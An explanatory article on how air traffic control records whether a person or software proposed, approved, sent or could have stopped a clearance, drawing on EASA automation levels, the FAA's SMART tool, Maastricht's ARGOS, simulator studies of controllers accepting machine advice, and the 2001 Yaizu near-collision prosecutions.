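# Recording Who Decided, Human or Machine, in Air Traffic Control, and on What Basis

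## How air traffic decisions are shared between people and machines

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving in good order. Licensed controllers on the ground watch the traffic, decide what each aircraft should do next, and instruct the pilots. Computers have helped them for decades, mostly by tracking aircraft and warning of danger. Some newer software proposes routes or climbs for a person to approve, and a few projects aim to build software that sends the instruction itself. When people and software both contribute to an instruction, an accident investigator, a court or the controller's employer may need to know which of them decided it, and from what information. Aviation has long recorded what people say on the radio and what aircraft do. Recording who or what made a decision is newer and harder, and the difficulty starts with how people and software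 divide the work.

### One controller, one sector

Service providers, the organisations that run air traffic control (such as NATS in the United Kingdom), divide the airspace into sectors, each with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling. A controller is responsible for every aircraft in one sector, often with a colleague who coordinates with the neighbouring sectors. The controller's screen shows the surveillance picture, which gives each aircraft's position, height and identity, taken from radar and from signals the aircraft send out. Flight strips, on paper or on a screen, list each flight's details and the instructions it has received.

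A controller's core duty is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a minimum distance apart. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course that NATS gives its trainees, in which any two aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Near airports the horizontal minimum is often smaller. The course also teaches trainees to give instructions that would keep the aircraft separated even if no further instructions followed.

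When a pilot wants to climb through the level of another aircraft crossing their path, a controller could allow the climb and plan to turn the climbing aircraft away two minutes later. That may well work, but it would fail if the radio channel were blocked or the pilot responded slowly. A careful controller stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, or turns the other aircraft to pass behind the climbing one before clearing it to climb. An examiner marks the riskier method down even when nothing goes wrong.

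An instruction or permission of this kind is called a clearance, and most are given by voice radio. The pilot reads the clearance back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Others go by data link, as text messages that the crew accepts or refuses with a key press. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, plans to add a check by ground computer. The computer would compare the level in a climb or descent clearance sent by data link with the level the crew has selected, which the aircraft transmits to the ground. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, calls this closing the loop.

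Before an aircraft leaves a sector, its controller and the next sector's controller agree on a point and a level for the transfer. The first controller has to deliver the aircraft on those terms or negotiate new ones, and then tells the pilot to change to the next sector's radio frequency. This happens many times on a long flight, so even without automation, many people help decide a single aircraft's path.

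Traffic managers plan for the airspace as a whole, often hours ahead. They change routes and departure times to match the number of flights to what the sectors and airports can handle. They do not separate individual aircraft. If a traffic manager sends forty flights north around a storm, some sectors fill and others empty, but a controller still gives each flight its clearances. People outside aviation tend to confuse the two jobs, and much of the American debate in 2026 about AI in air traffic control depended on the difference between them.

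### Machines that inform, advise or act

Much of the equipment, including the surveillance picture and the ground conflict alert, only provides information. The alert warns on the controller's screen that two aircraft are about to lose separation, but it doesn't suggest a remedy, so the controller has to find one, usually in seconds. Other tools predict further in advance which flights will come too close.

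Displays that show the safe options without recommending one fall between informing and advising. *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes the Travel Space Representation, which shows all the regions where a controller could place a new waypoint without causing a conflict or too much delay. The same paper reports that Maastricht put LORD, a display for conflict resolution support, into use in 2024. This is slightly at odds with the statement by Carvell and colleagues that today's tools predict conflicts "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". The two are consistent if showing the safe options does not count as suggesting one, but that distinction is thin.

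The airborne collision avoidance system, usually TCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. International rules require them to follow this advice even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite, and while they do so the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others. One of the oldest machines in the air traffic system can therefore already override a controller's instructions, for about half a minute at a time. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself.

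Computers at neighbouring centres also automatically exchange routine messages about approaching flights. People have worried little about who decided to send these messages, because their content follows from a clearance that a person gave.

### The EASA levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a finer scale than informing, advising and acting. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning defines three levels, each split in two. At Level 1 the system supports a person, who takes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions by itself, but the person directs it, has full oversight and can override it. At Level 3 the system has full authority to decide and act, and a person either monitors from a distance or plays no part.

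| Level | EASA's label | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | A model predicts how fast an aircraft will climb and draws the result on the controller's screen |
| 1B | Assistance in decision and action selection | Software recommends a new route, and a traffic manager accepts or rejects it |
| 2A | Cooperation between person and system | Software sends each departing aircraft its next radio frequency by data link, and the controller can stop it |
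| 2B | Collaboration between person and system | Controller and software share out the conflicts in a sector and change the split as traffic builds |
| 3A | System decides and acts, safeguarded by a person | Software clears quiet night traffic while a controller stands by |
| 3B | System decides and acts unsupervised | Software runs a sector with no controller on duty |

The examples illustrate the definitions but are not EASA's own. The last one is hypothetical and goes further than any official European plan discussed here.

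The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for accountability. Up to Level 2, EASA holds that the person "consistently remains accountable for the operations", and that existing practice on accountability can continue. For Level 3, it concedes that giving the system authority will require separate thought about who is accountable for the result. EASA (2026) has since begun that work in proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August and explores Level 3 operations in which the person may be remote or absent. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain of aviation.

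The scale in Issue 02 covers only machine learning, which much of the automation in air traffic control does not use. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, part of the European plan for modernising air traffic management, notes that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI. The roadmap therefore defines its own levels by the person's role, which changes from enhanced decision-maker to director, then to supervisor (who decides, for instance, which aircraft the automation should guide), and finally to safeguarder of a system that otherwise runs by itself. Whether the software learned its rules or a programmer wrote them does not affect who decided, though it may greatly affect how easily anyone can explain the decision afterwards.

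The roadmap's cautious forecast puts Europe at level 0 of the ladder in 2030, level 2 in 2035, and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045, with a person still supervising at level 4.

### SMART in the United States

The largest deployment in late 2026 is American, and it ranks low on the EASA scale. On 22 June the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave a contract to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that had made similar software for airline dispatchers. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) put the contract at $875 million over 12 years. The FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence to Deploy State-of-the-Art Air Traffic Control Software* (2026) shows that this pays for both a new data system for managing traffic flow across the country and an enhancement within it called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and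 Trajectories), although news reports often give the figure as the price of a single AI tool.

SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend better routes. The FAA began using it on 21 September for the airspace around three Washington-area airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward proposals to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities. Local managers there decide whether to adopt them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated throughout.

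In an interview carried by KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said, "The machine never makes a decision." By EASA's definitions that is correct, and SMART belongs at 1B. But his statement is only about who has the authority to reject a proposal, not how often anyone does. A manager who approved every proposal without checking it would be classified the same way as one who checked each against the weather.

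It is also not certain who accepts SMART's suggestions. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. If an airline takes up a suggestion, the person who accepts it is presumably an airline dispatcher, who works outside the FAA.

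Objections to SMART came early and continue. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had taken no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce, according to WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). In a letter dated 9 October, which CNA reported on the 13th, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the project. They said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train safety staff on the tool. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, signed the letter even though he had said days earlier that a conversation with Bedford had eased some worries, as Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

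On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres. By then, the agency said, the tool had helped reroute 180 flights and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, which is little evidence for judging a national system, though it also means that little could have gone wrong yet. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats asked what performance data justified the expansion and how the FAA measures the use of SMART's recommendations. At the December hearing, Bedford pointed to a safety officer working within the project and to the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but named no specific benchmarks when Representative Hank Johnson asked for them.

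### ARGOS at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that runs the Maastricht centre, aims for more radical automation with its ARGOS project. The system would show the controller the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, "autonomously execute them under certain conditions (e.g. night traffic)". According to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* slides (2019), the idea began as a wish for a system that could do the job between one and three in the morning.

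ARGOS must satisfy rules that a controller would recognise. It must keep traffic free of conflict, with a margin that grows with uncertainty. In the version Hendrickx presented, the margin was 5 nautical miles for the present, 6 for one minute ahead and 8 for eight minutes ahead. The 2019 figures for one and eight minutes were 5.5 and 6.5. Within that limit, the software tries to send each aircraft straight to its exit point, climb it as early as possible and bring it down as late as possible, while keeping it inside the sector and in sequence. Maastricht chose to fully automate a narrow class of easy traffic and widen that class over time, leaving complex traffic to people with strong support. It did not want to automate one task after another until controllers were left watching a machine.

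The 2019 slides show the drawback of that choice. In complex traffic the controller takes all decisions and knows of every one. In basic traffic the controller is "barely in the loop", unaware of some of the decisions and actions. The slides give two justifications: controllers already do not attend to every aircraft at every moment, and ARGOS will be able to bring the controller back in when necessary. The first has some force. The second is a claim about how the software will behave in exactly the situations its designers did not class as basic, which is hard to prove in advance. Basic traffic under ARGOS would also seem to belong at EASA's Level 3A, since a controller who does not know of a decision can hardly have full oversight of it. Maastricht seems to have recognised the consequence, since Hendrickx's slides describe an expected shift in legal liability from operators towards organisations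 and manufacturers, and from negligence towards defective products.

None of this appears to be in service, based on published sources. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that ARGOS was a prototype not yet in operation, and EUROCONTROL's factsheet still describes its abilities in the future tense. Carvell and colleagues also wrote that ARGOS uses heuristics, or rules of thumb written by people, rather than the newest AI methods, although Hendrickx also lists trained models for predicting speeds and rates of climb.

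### The British agents

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in letting software control traffic alone, but only in simulation. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, put two programs through an adapted version of the NATS basic course. Hawk follows rules drawn from training material and interviews with controllers. Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths by trial and improvement. Each ran three half-hour exercises in a fictional sector while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then gave the final grades.

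The human in the paper's title phrase "human-in-the-loop" was an examiner. Nobody approved Hawk's or Falcon's clearances before the simulated aircraft followed them, so the phrase can mislead.

In January 2025 both programs failed on safety, controlling and planning, and only Falcon passed on coordination with neighbouring sectors. After its makers revised the rules, Hawk was assessed again in August and passed everything except safety. Neither program lost separation in the exercises the assessors commented on, but both failed on safety because they did not meet the standard that trainees learn in the classroom. The assessor found six cases where Hawk had failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe clearance. The programs also had an easier job than a trainee does, since they sent commands straight to the simulator and did not have to speak or catch a pilot's mistaken readback.

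These 2025 results come from two hand-built designs and are little evidence of what the strongest AI systems of late 2026 could do with the same course. They do show that experts can judge machine control. At least seven instructors marked each of 19 scenarios that mixed human trainees with agents, and they agreed with one another about as well on the machines as on the people. As of June 2026 the project was still research. NATS's *AAWG members stood together* (2026) describes showing it to other service providers at the company's development lab as an example of testing before deployment.

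An examiner in a simulator knows beforehand who is in control, but in a real sector this may be unclear. For example, planning software might route a flight around a storm with a traffic manager's consent. A controller then clears the flight to descend, choosing from options on a display, and the clearance goes out by data link. Another aircraft, under automatic control that night, is climbing towards it. A collision avoidance system orders one crew to climb, and the two aircraft pass a few hundred feet apart. It may then be hard to tell which person or system made each decision.

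## Telling a human action from a machine action

Asking who decided a clearance means asking who came up with it, who authorised it, who sent it, and who, if anyone, could have stopped it. The answer to each question may be a person or a machine. A controller working alone does nearly all of these things at once, but when software takes part, they can be split among four different actors.

The proposer suggests the action, the approver authorises it, and the executor carries it out, which for a clearance means speaking it on the radio or sending it by data link. The crew then flies the clearance or refuses it, so pilots also have roles in the resulting manoeuvre. The monitor is whoever could have stopped the action in time.

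An organisation can make someone a monitor without giving them the means to do the job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, hold that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Otherwise, they warn, people have only an illusion of control. By this test, a controller with a stop button isn't a monitor if nothing on the screen shows that a clearance is about to go out. An analyst who studies last month's clearances isn't one either, although Gaube and colleagues reasonably count that slower work as oversight of the system as a whole.

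### Why one label is not enough

Suppose software suggests that a flight climb to 35,000 feet, a controller clicks to accept, and a ground computer sends the message. If the log labels this only "human" or "machine", it omits either that the controller may never have considered a climb or that nothing would have been sent without the click. The label can't be based on the sender alone, since a computer transmits every data link clearance, including those that a controller thought of and typed alone.

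| Arrangement | Proposer | Approver | Executor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller works unaided, by radio | Controller | Controller | Controller | Colleague on the sector, if there is one |
| Controller composes a data link message | Controller | Controller | Ground computer | Colleague, if there is one |
| Controller accepts a proposal and speaks it | Software | Controller | Controller | Colleague, if there is one |
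| Controller accepts a proposal and software sends it | Software | Controller | Software | Colleague, if there is one |
| Controller alters a proposal and software sends it | Software and controller | Controller | Software | Colleague, if there is one |
| Software acts unless the controller vetoes | Software | Software, under a standing rule | Software | Controller |
| Software controls a flight that the controller delegated | Software | Software, under the delegation | Software | Controller |

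The approver in the last two rows is open to dispute. A controller who delegates a flight gives the software standing permission to control it. It is more accurate to treat the delegation as one action, which the controller approved, and each later clearance as another, which the software approved under that permission. One could also call the controller the approver of everything that follows, but that would credit them with choosing a climb that they may first learn of when the new level appears beside the aircraft on the screen.

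The name "approver" identifies whose choice released the clearance, not who must answer for it. Software can therefore be the approver even if, as a lawyer might object, it cannot authorise anything. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) wrote in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that legal and certification hurdles kept automated decisions out of live tactical control and left the controller with ultimate responsibility.

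If "who decided?" must have a single answer, the best one is the approver of the particular clearance, who made the last choice before it went out. In most of the hard cases, it is unclear who the approver was or whether the approver really chose anything.

### Six hard cases

A controller who accepts the software's proposal within a second has approved it, at least in form. A second is hardly long enough to check a proposal against the surrounding traffic, but it is long enough to recognise a plan one has already made, so the speed of the click is weak evidence of who decided. It would help to know what the controller did in the minute before. Maastricht's controllers have a tool called VERA that predicts how close any two flights will come. If the controller had just used it on the two flights involved, or had begun to enter the same clearance, the click probably confirmed a human decision.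 If the controller had been busy with another part of the sector, the approval was probably a formality.

When the controller only monitors, the software approves and executes its own proposals unless the controller vetoes them in time. A controller who reads the notice of a proposal and deliberately lets it run has approved it in substance, but the log would look the same if the controller had been on the telephone and missed the notice. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know whether the notice was on that controller's screen, for how long, and whether the controller did anything to acknowledge it. An "approve now" button would remove most of the doubt, but it would require the click that the veto arrangement was meant to save.

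That drawback may outweigh the benefit for routine messages. De Rooij and colleagues questioned six controllers, who were open to automatic transfers of flights to the next sector as long as they could reject a transfer or start one early.

The software found four solutions and showed the controller three, and the controller approved one of them. The controller made that choice, but the software had already decided to leave out the fourth. Few would object if it did so because a third aircraft was in the way, but if it did so to save fuel, the controller might have chosen differently had the fourth been shown. The full list of solutions the software found, together with the rule that removed one, shows what the software decided. It also matters whether the controller was free to issue an instruction that was not among the three.

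A milder form of this has already occurred in an experiment. MAHALO, an EU-funded project, built software that suggested ways to resolve conflicts. Each suggestion turned only one of the two aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the European Commission's site for research results. The report warns that such a suggestion can steer controllers, because they use it as a reference point when judging the conflict.

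When a controller reads a machine's clearance aloud, the software is the proposer and the controller is the approver and executor. Anyone who hears only the radio recording will assume the controller also proposed the clearance, because nothing in the wording shows otherwise. In the MUFASA experiment, researchers showed sixteen controllers advice that supposedly came from software, but some of it was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solutions. The controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. If controllers can mistake their own solutions for a machine's, an investigator is unlikely to be able to tell the two apart by content. To settle this case, the investigator needs to know whether the proposal was on the screen before the controller pressed the transmit key. Even if it was, the controller may have had the same idea independently,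 in which case there were two proposers.

Two people may share one login if a controller takes over from a colleague who hasn't signed out, or if a trainee works under an instructor's account. The log then correctly shows that a person approved the clearance, but not which person. The duty roster and the voice on the frequency may identify them. A trainee probably proposed and executed the clearance while the instructor monitored, but if the instructor said "go on, then", the instructor approved it. If software also sent clearances under a person's account, the log would not even show whether a human or a machine had acted.

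**A controller delegates a flight to software and takes it back midway.** Say the software clears the flight to climb at 10:04, the controller takes it back at 10:05, and the climb brings it too close to another aircraft at 10:06. By then the controller has control of the flight, but the aircraft is still following a clearance that the software proposed, approved and sent. The controller has had full power to cancel the climb since 10:05, so they are at least the clearance's monitor from that time. The facts needed are the exact time of the handback, the clearances still in force at that moment, and whether the controller's screen showed them.

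### Delegating one flight at a time

Handbacks matter because a leading European plan is to delegate control to software flight by flight, which is the principle behind Maastricht's ARGOS project. De Rooij and colleagues would also divide the work this way, giving software complete control of some flights and leaving the rest entirely to the controller. They prefer this to automating one task at a time for all flights, because checking the software's solution can take a controller as long as finding one.

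In the European roadmap, flight-by-flight delegation corresponds to level 3, the supervisor's level. SESAR Joint Undertaking adds that the supervisor can override the automation when they have relevant information that it lacks. For example, a controller might have heard by telephone that a military area is about to open. At this level it is fairly easy to identify who delegated a flight, since a particular person did so at a particular time.

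Human and machine actions are harder to tell apart at level 4, the safeguarder's level. When the system is at risk of leaving the limits within which it may run by itself, it suggests a return to level 3 or lower. The delegation therefore comes from whoever set those limits, perhaps an engineering team at the service provider months earlier. The return also reverses the usual roles, because the software proposes that a person take over and the person approves. Someone must also decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. Europe's target date for level 4 is almost two decades away, so there is time to work this out.

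Parys and Hendrickx write in *MUAC CONOPS 2030* that Maastricht aims for software that can control simple data link flights "autonomously" while "working under full control and supervision of controllers". Experiments can partly answer whether controllers can fully supervise flights they have handed over to software, and de Rooij and colleagues tested a closely related question.

Six Maastricht controllers each handled the same simulated traffic, 104 flights over 95 minutes, in a sector above the Netherlands and part of Germany. The controller either took each arriving flight or delegated it to the software, and could reverse that choice at any time. The software, which followed simple rules, could change a flight's level but not its heading or route, and it kept only its own flights apart from one another. The controller had to resolve any conflict between a delegated flight and one of their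 own.

Controllers held flights for only 23% of the total flight time and the software held them for the rest, yet controllers issued 51% of all clearances. This was because controllers often took a flight briefly, sent it on a more direct route (which the software couldn't do) and delegated it back to the software. Of the flights that were transferred between the two, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. A record that named one controlling actor per flight would have been wrong about many flights.

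The controllers had a good sense of how much they had delegated, and their estimates of the share fell within eight percentage points of the true median. But all six said they paid less attention to the delegated flights, much as they would to flights already transferred to another sector, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. In one case, a conflict alert surprised a controller when one of his own flights came into conflict with a delegated one. He said the delegated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft", blue being the colour of the software's flights.

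That controller was formally the monitor of every clearance the software sent, but for that flight he had the control that Gaube and colleagues require without the understanding. This was a single incident among six people, in a simulator without wind, radio or slow pilots, so it can't show how often this would happen in service. It still poses a difficulty for any plan that relies on controllers to supervise flights they have delegated, since delegation is largely meant to let them pay less attention to those flights.

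Later work has tried to reduce such mixed conflicts by choosing the flights better. In the first experiment, coloured labels suggested which flights to delegate, based on simple rules about height change or sector, and most controllers ignored them. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, reports a more realistic follow-up with more capable software. Controllers preferred suggestions based on how flights would affect one another, and these brought small efficiency gains over a simpler scheme based on traffic flow. He concluded that the software should be able to issue the same instructions as a controller and should follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator* describes a trial in which two professional controllers used a Delft algorithm that sorts incoming flights by their predicted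 interactions.

An algorithm of this kind becomes the proposer of the delegation. If its choice takes effect by default, it is also the approver, and the controller has chosen neither the clearance nor the delegation. The delegation therefore needs its own entry, with the same four roles as any clearance.

### When an approval is a real decision

The two conditions for a monitor also apply to an approver. An approval is a real decision if the approver could judge the proposal and could have done something else. A recorded click is not evidence that either condition was met. Experiments, all in simulators, give some idea of what controllers do with machine advice.

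The largest of these were part of MAHALO. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses data from 32 of them. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* reports 36 participants and dates the two rounds to the winter of 2021–22 and the spring of 2022.

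Each controller first solved 36 short conflicts by hand. Several weeks later they supervised software that handled the routine work and suggested a new heading for one aircraft in each conflict. The suggestions came from three models. One copied the individual controller's habits, another copied the group's, and the third ignored habits and optimised for safe separation and short routes. The display was a bare line showing the new heading, a diagram of the safe headings, or the diagram with a written explanation. Every controller saw each of the nine combinations of model and display in two different conflicts.

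Controllers had an unusually fine-grained set of responses. They could accept the advice as it stood, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its level instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advice and work with the other aircraft, but in Italy they could not. An Italian controller who disliked the choice of aircraft could still alter the instruction, but lacked an approver's full authority. In the project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) observe that responsibility without authority "is not the best position to be in", and recommend the full range of responses.

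The paper gives patterns and significance tests rather than overall acceptance rates. In one Italian conflict, controllers mostly accepted the optimised advice unchanged and made small changes to the other two kinds. In Sweden, they mostly accepted the advice that copied their own habits and often altered the optimised advice. This is probably because the optimised models differed. The Italian one aimed for about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft and gave its advice early, while the Swedish one aimed for about 10.5 and gave it late. Controllers responded better the closer the advice came to the distance they normally keep.

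Late timing alone may make it harder to tell whether the software's advice led to an action. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that advice reach controllers before they have decided what to do. If it arrives afterwards, the controller can only compare it with an existing plan. An investigator can then conclude from an acceptance that the two plans agreed, but not that the software's proposal led to the action.

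Controllers did not accept more advice when given fuller explanations, and may have accepted less. In one Italian conflict with the written explanation, the nine controllers whose usual distance was near the software's target made a median change of zero to that distance, while the other nine changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. This suggests that the controllers understood the advice and judged it against their own standards. For anyone checking whether approvals are real, regular small changes are more reassuring than a perfect acceptance rate.

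In one of the two Swedish conflicts, controllers responded significantly faster to advice that copied their own habits than to advice that copied the group's. A controller who accepts advice with a one-second click may therefore simply agree with it.

Live control differs from these sessions in ways that probably make approval harder. The simulator presented one conflict at a time and paused after each response so that the controller could rate the advice, and nobody had to talk to pilots. The researchers also repeated each conflict nine times, which would not happen in live traffic. A controller with twenty aircraft, two of them calling at once, has less time to compare distances. According to CORDIS, advice can also add work, since the controller must evaluate the software's solution as well as their own.

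Actual acceptance rates come from an older and much smaller experiment. In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to find out why the MUFASA controllers had rejected their own solutions (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). Fourteen Swedish participants, five experienced and nine still in training, solved the same disguised conflict four times by hand. Two weeks later they received advice on it that followed either their own style or a colleague's.

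| Group | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced controllers | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Trainees, all advice | 26 of 36 | 72% |
| Trainees, advice in their own style | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Trainees, advice in a colleague's style | 12 of 18 | 67% |

The difference between the two styles was not statistically significant. Two members of the experienced group agreed with the statement that they had accepted advice without agreeing with it, and one commented that they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions. The researchers suspected an "accept all" strategy. The evidence is mixed, since the same controllers generally reported high agreement with the advice. But if the suspicion is right, some of those 19 acceptances by experienced controllers were approvals in form only.

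By contrast, MAHALO's controllers described themselves as open to using the software but less keen to accept every proposal without inspecting it first, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*. Both findings may be true, since people can sincerely intend to check and then stop once the advice has been good for a while.

The 2015 experiment also tested the effect of labels. The researchers told the experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation, although the solutions were the same. The controllers rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and closer to what they would have done, and the supposedly automatic advice as riskier. The sample was tiny, and the labels made no difference to acceptance. Even so, it would be wise to assume that someone reading a log after an accident could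 have the same bias and judge an identical clearance more harshly because it was marked "machine".

The 2015 figures are least informative about whether a controller would catch bad advice, which matters most for safety. The researchers told participants beforehand that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Accepting every suggestion was therefore safe and even sensible, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether participants checked the suggestions before approving them. Westin and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a diagnostic aid was wrong in 20% of trials, yet one group of undergraduates still went along with it most of the time. Students have less training than controllers and less at stake. A fairer test would include a few unsafe suggestions in a simulator session with licensed controllers and count how many they approved.

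## Why it should be clear who or what acted

A service provider could avoid most of these puzzles with a simple rule that the controller on duty answers for every clearance in the sector, whoever or whatever suggested it. Current practice is close to this, and it means pilots, investigators and courts always know whom to ask. Whether the rule is good enough depends on what "answers for" means. In discussions of accidents the phrase can have four meanings, and a person may be answerable in one sense but not the others.

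### Cause, responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose software proposes that a heavily loaded flight climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, through the level of another flight cruising at 34,000. The software predicts that the climb will finish before their paths cross. The controller looks at the predicted paths, sees plenty of room and accepts the proposal. The aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted, and the two pass 3 nautical miles apart horizontally and 500 feet vertically, which is a loss of separation.

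A cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. The causes of the loss of separation include the software's estimate of the climb, the controller's click, the aircraft's load and the provider's decision to install the tool. Calling something a cause is not yet a criticism of anybody.

A person is responsible for an outcome if it was their job to secure or prevent it and they had the knowledge and control to do so. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), treated the job and the capacity as separate senses of "responsibility". Here the controller had the job of keeping the aircraft separated, but could not have found the mistake by checking the proposal against the predicted paths on the screen, because both came from the same faulty estimate. Once the climb began, the controller could have noticed that it was slow. How much responsibility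 they bear depends largely on how long the slowness was visible and what else was happening in the sector.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others who can judge it. An accountable person may turn out to have done nothing wrong. Liability is a legal obligation to pay damages or face punishment. It can exist without blame, since a supplier may have to pay for a defective product even if nobody there was careless. People are also often to blame without being liable, because most mistakes break no law.

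| | Controller | Software | Service provider | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Yes, by accepting the climb | Yes, by overestimating the climb rate | Yes, by putting the tool into use | Yes, by building the prediction |
| Responsibility | For separation, as far as the error was visible | None | For the choice of tool and its safety margins | For the quality of the prediction |
| Accountability | Explains the acceptance | None, though its logs may help others explain | Explains why controllers could rely on the tool | Explains how it tested the tool |
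| Liability | Perhaps discipline or prosecution, depending on the country | None | Damages, had anyone suffered harm | Damages, if the product was defective |

The software appears only in the first row. It can affect what happens, but it has no job, cannot be questioned and has no money or liberty to lose. Every other entry belongs to a person or an organisation, and which one depends on what the software did.

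### The near-collision over Yaizu

Japanese courts had to draw these distinctions after two Japan Airlines flights nearly collided near Yaizu on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller at the Tokyo centre was handling a busy sector under a supervisor's instruction. Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing to 39,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet, and both the trainee and the supervisor had forgotten it. The Supreme Court of Japan later described the final minute almost second by second.

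| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:54:15 | The conflict alert appears on the controllers' screen |
| 15:54:27 to 15:54:32 | The trainee means to send 958 down to 35,000 feet but says "907". The crew of 907 reads the instruction back with its own flight number, and neither controller notices |
| 15:54:34 | The collision avoidance system on 958 orders a descent, and the captain complies |
| 15:54:35 | The system on 907 orders a climb. The captain has already begun to descend, and carries on |
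| 15:55:06 | The captain of 907 dives steeply to avoid the other aircraft |
| 15:55:11 | 907 passes about 10 metres below 958 |

The dive threw passengers and cabin crew into the air. The court counted 57 injured. In its July 2002 report, the Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission counted 100, nine of them seriously injured. The distance between the aircraft is also uncertain. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* (2022), an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, gives about 130 feet (40 metres).

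In 2001 the Japanese rules did not yet give the collision avoidance system priority over the controller. They only made it legal for a pilot to leave an assigned level to follow the system. The captain of 907 continued down because he could see the other aircraft, his engines were at idle, and he feared a stall if he tried to climb in the thin air. He also assumed that the controller was sending him down to separate the two flights, and he did not know whether 958 had a working collision avoidance system.

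Many things would have prevented the near-collision, such as the trainee saying the right flight number or the captain climbing. Defence lawyers pointed out that if 958 had stayed level, 907 would have been about 1,000 feet below it when the paths crossed. That was half the vertical distance the rules then required, but far more than 10 metres. On this account, the slip became dangerous only in combination with a correct order from a machine.

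The commission also looked for underlying causes. The conflict alert came about two and a half minutes late because its software could not allow for turning aircraft, and 907 was turning. The trainee had been trying to reach an American Airlines flight that was not yet on the frequency, and had just spoken to a flight numbered 952. The supervisor, who had not been taught how to supervise, was commenting on the trainee's earlier work when she should have been checking the radar. The airline's manuals and training had not made the captain sufficiently aware of how dangerous it was to go against the collision avoidance system.

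Prosecutors charged both controllers with professional negligence causing injury but did not pursue the captain, for lack of evidence according to SKYbrary. The Tokyo District Court acquitted the controllers in 2006, but the Tokyo High Court convicted them in 2008. *Making the skies safe for air travel* (The Japan Times, 2010) reported that the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four votes to one on 26 October 2010. The trainee received a suspended sentence of one year in prison and the supervisor a suspended sentence of eighteen months, and both lost their jobs. *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (The Japan Times, 2010) described them as the first controllers to bear criminal responsibility for a near-collision.

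The judges agreed on who had said what and when, but disagreed about cause and responsibility. The majority held that the captain's decision to keep descending was not an abnormal event, because the instruction had greatly influenced it, so the slip still counted as the legal cause. They also held that the controllers knew roughly how collision avoidance systems worked and so could have foreseen that 958 would receive an order to descend. The dissenting judge, Ryuko Sakurai, replied that the controllers had no display of those orders and learned of them only afterwards. She also thought they could not have expected a captain to fly against one.

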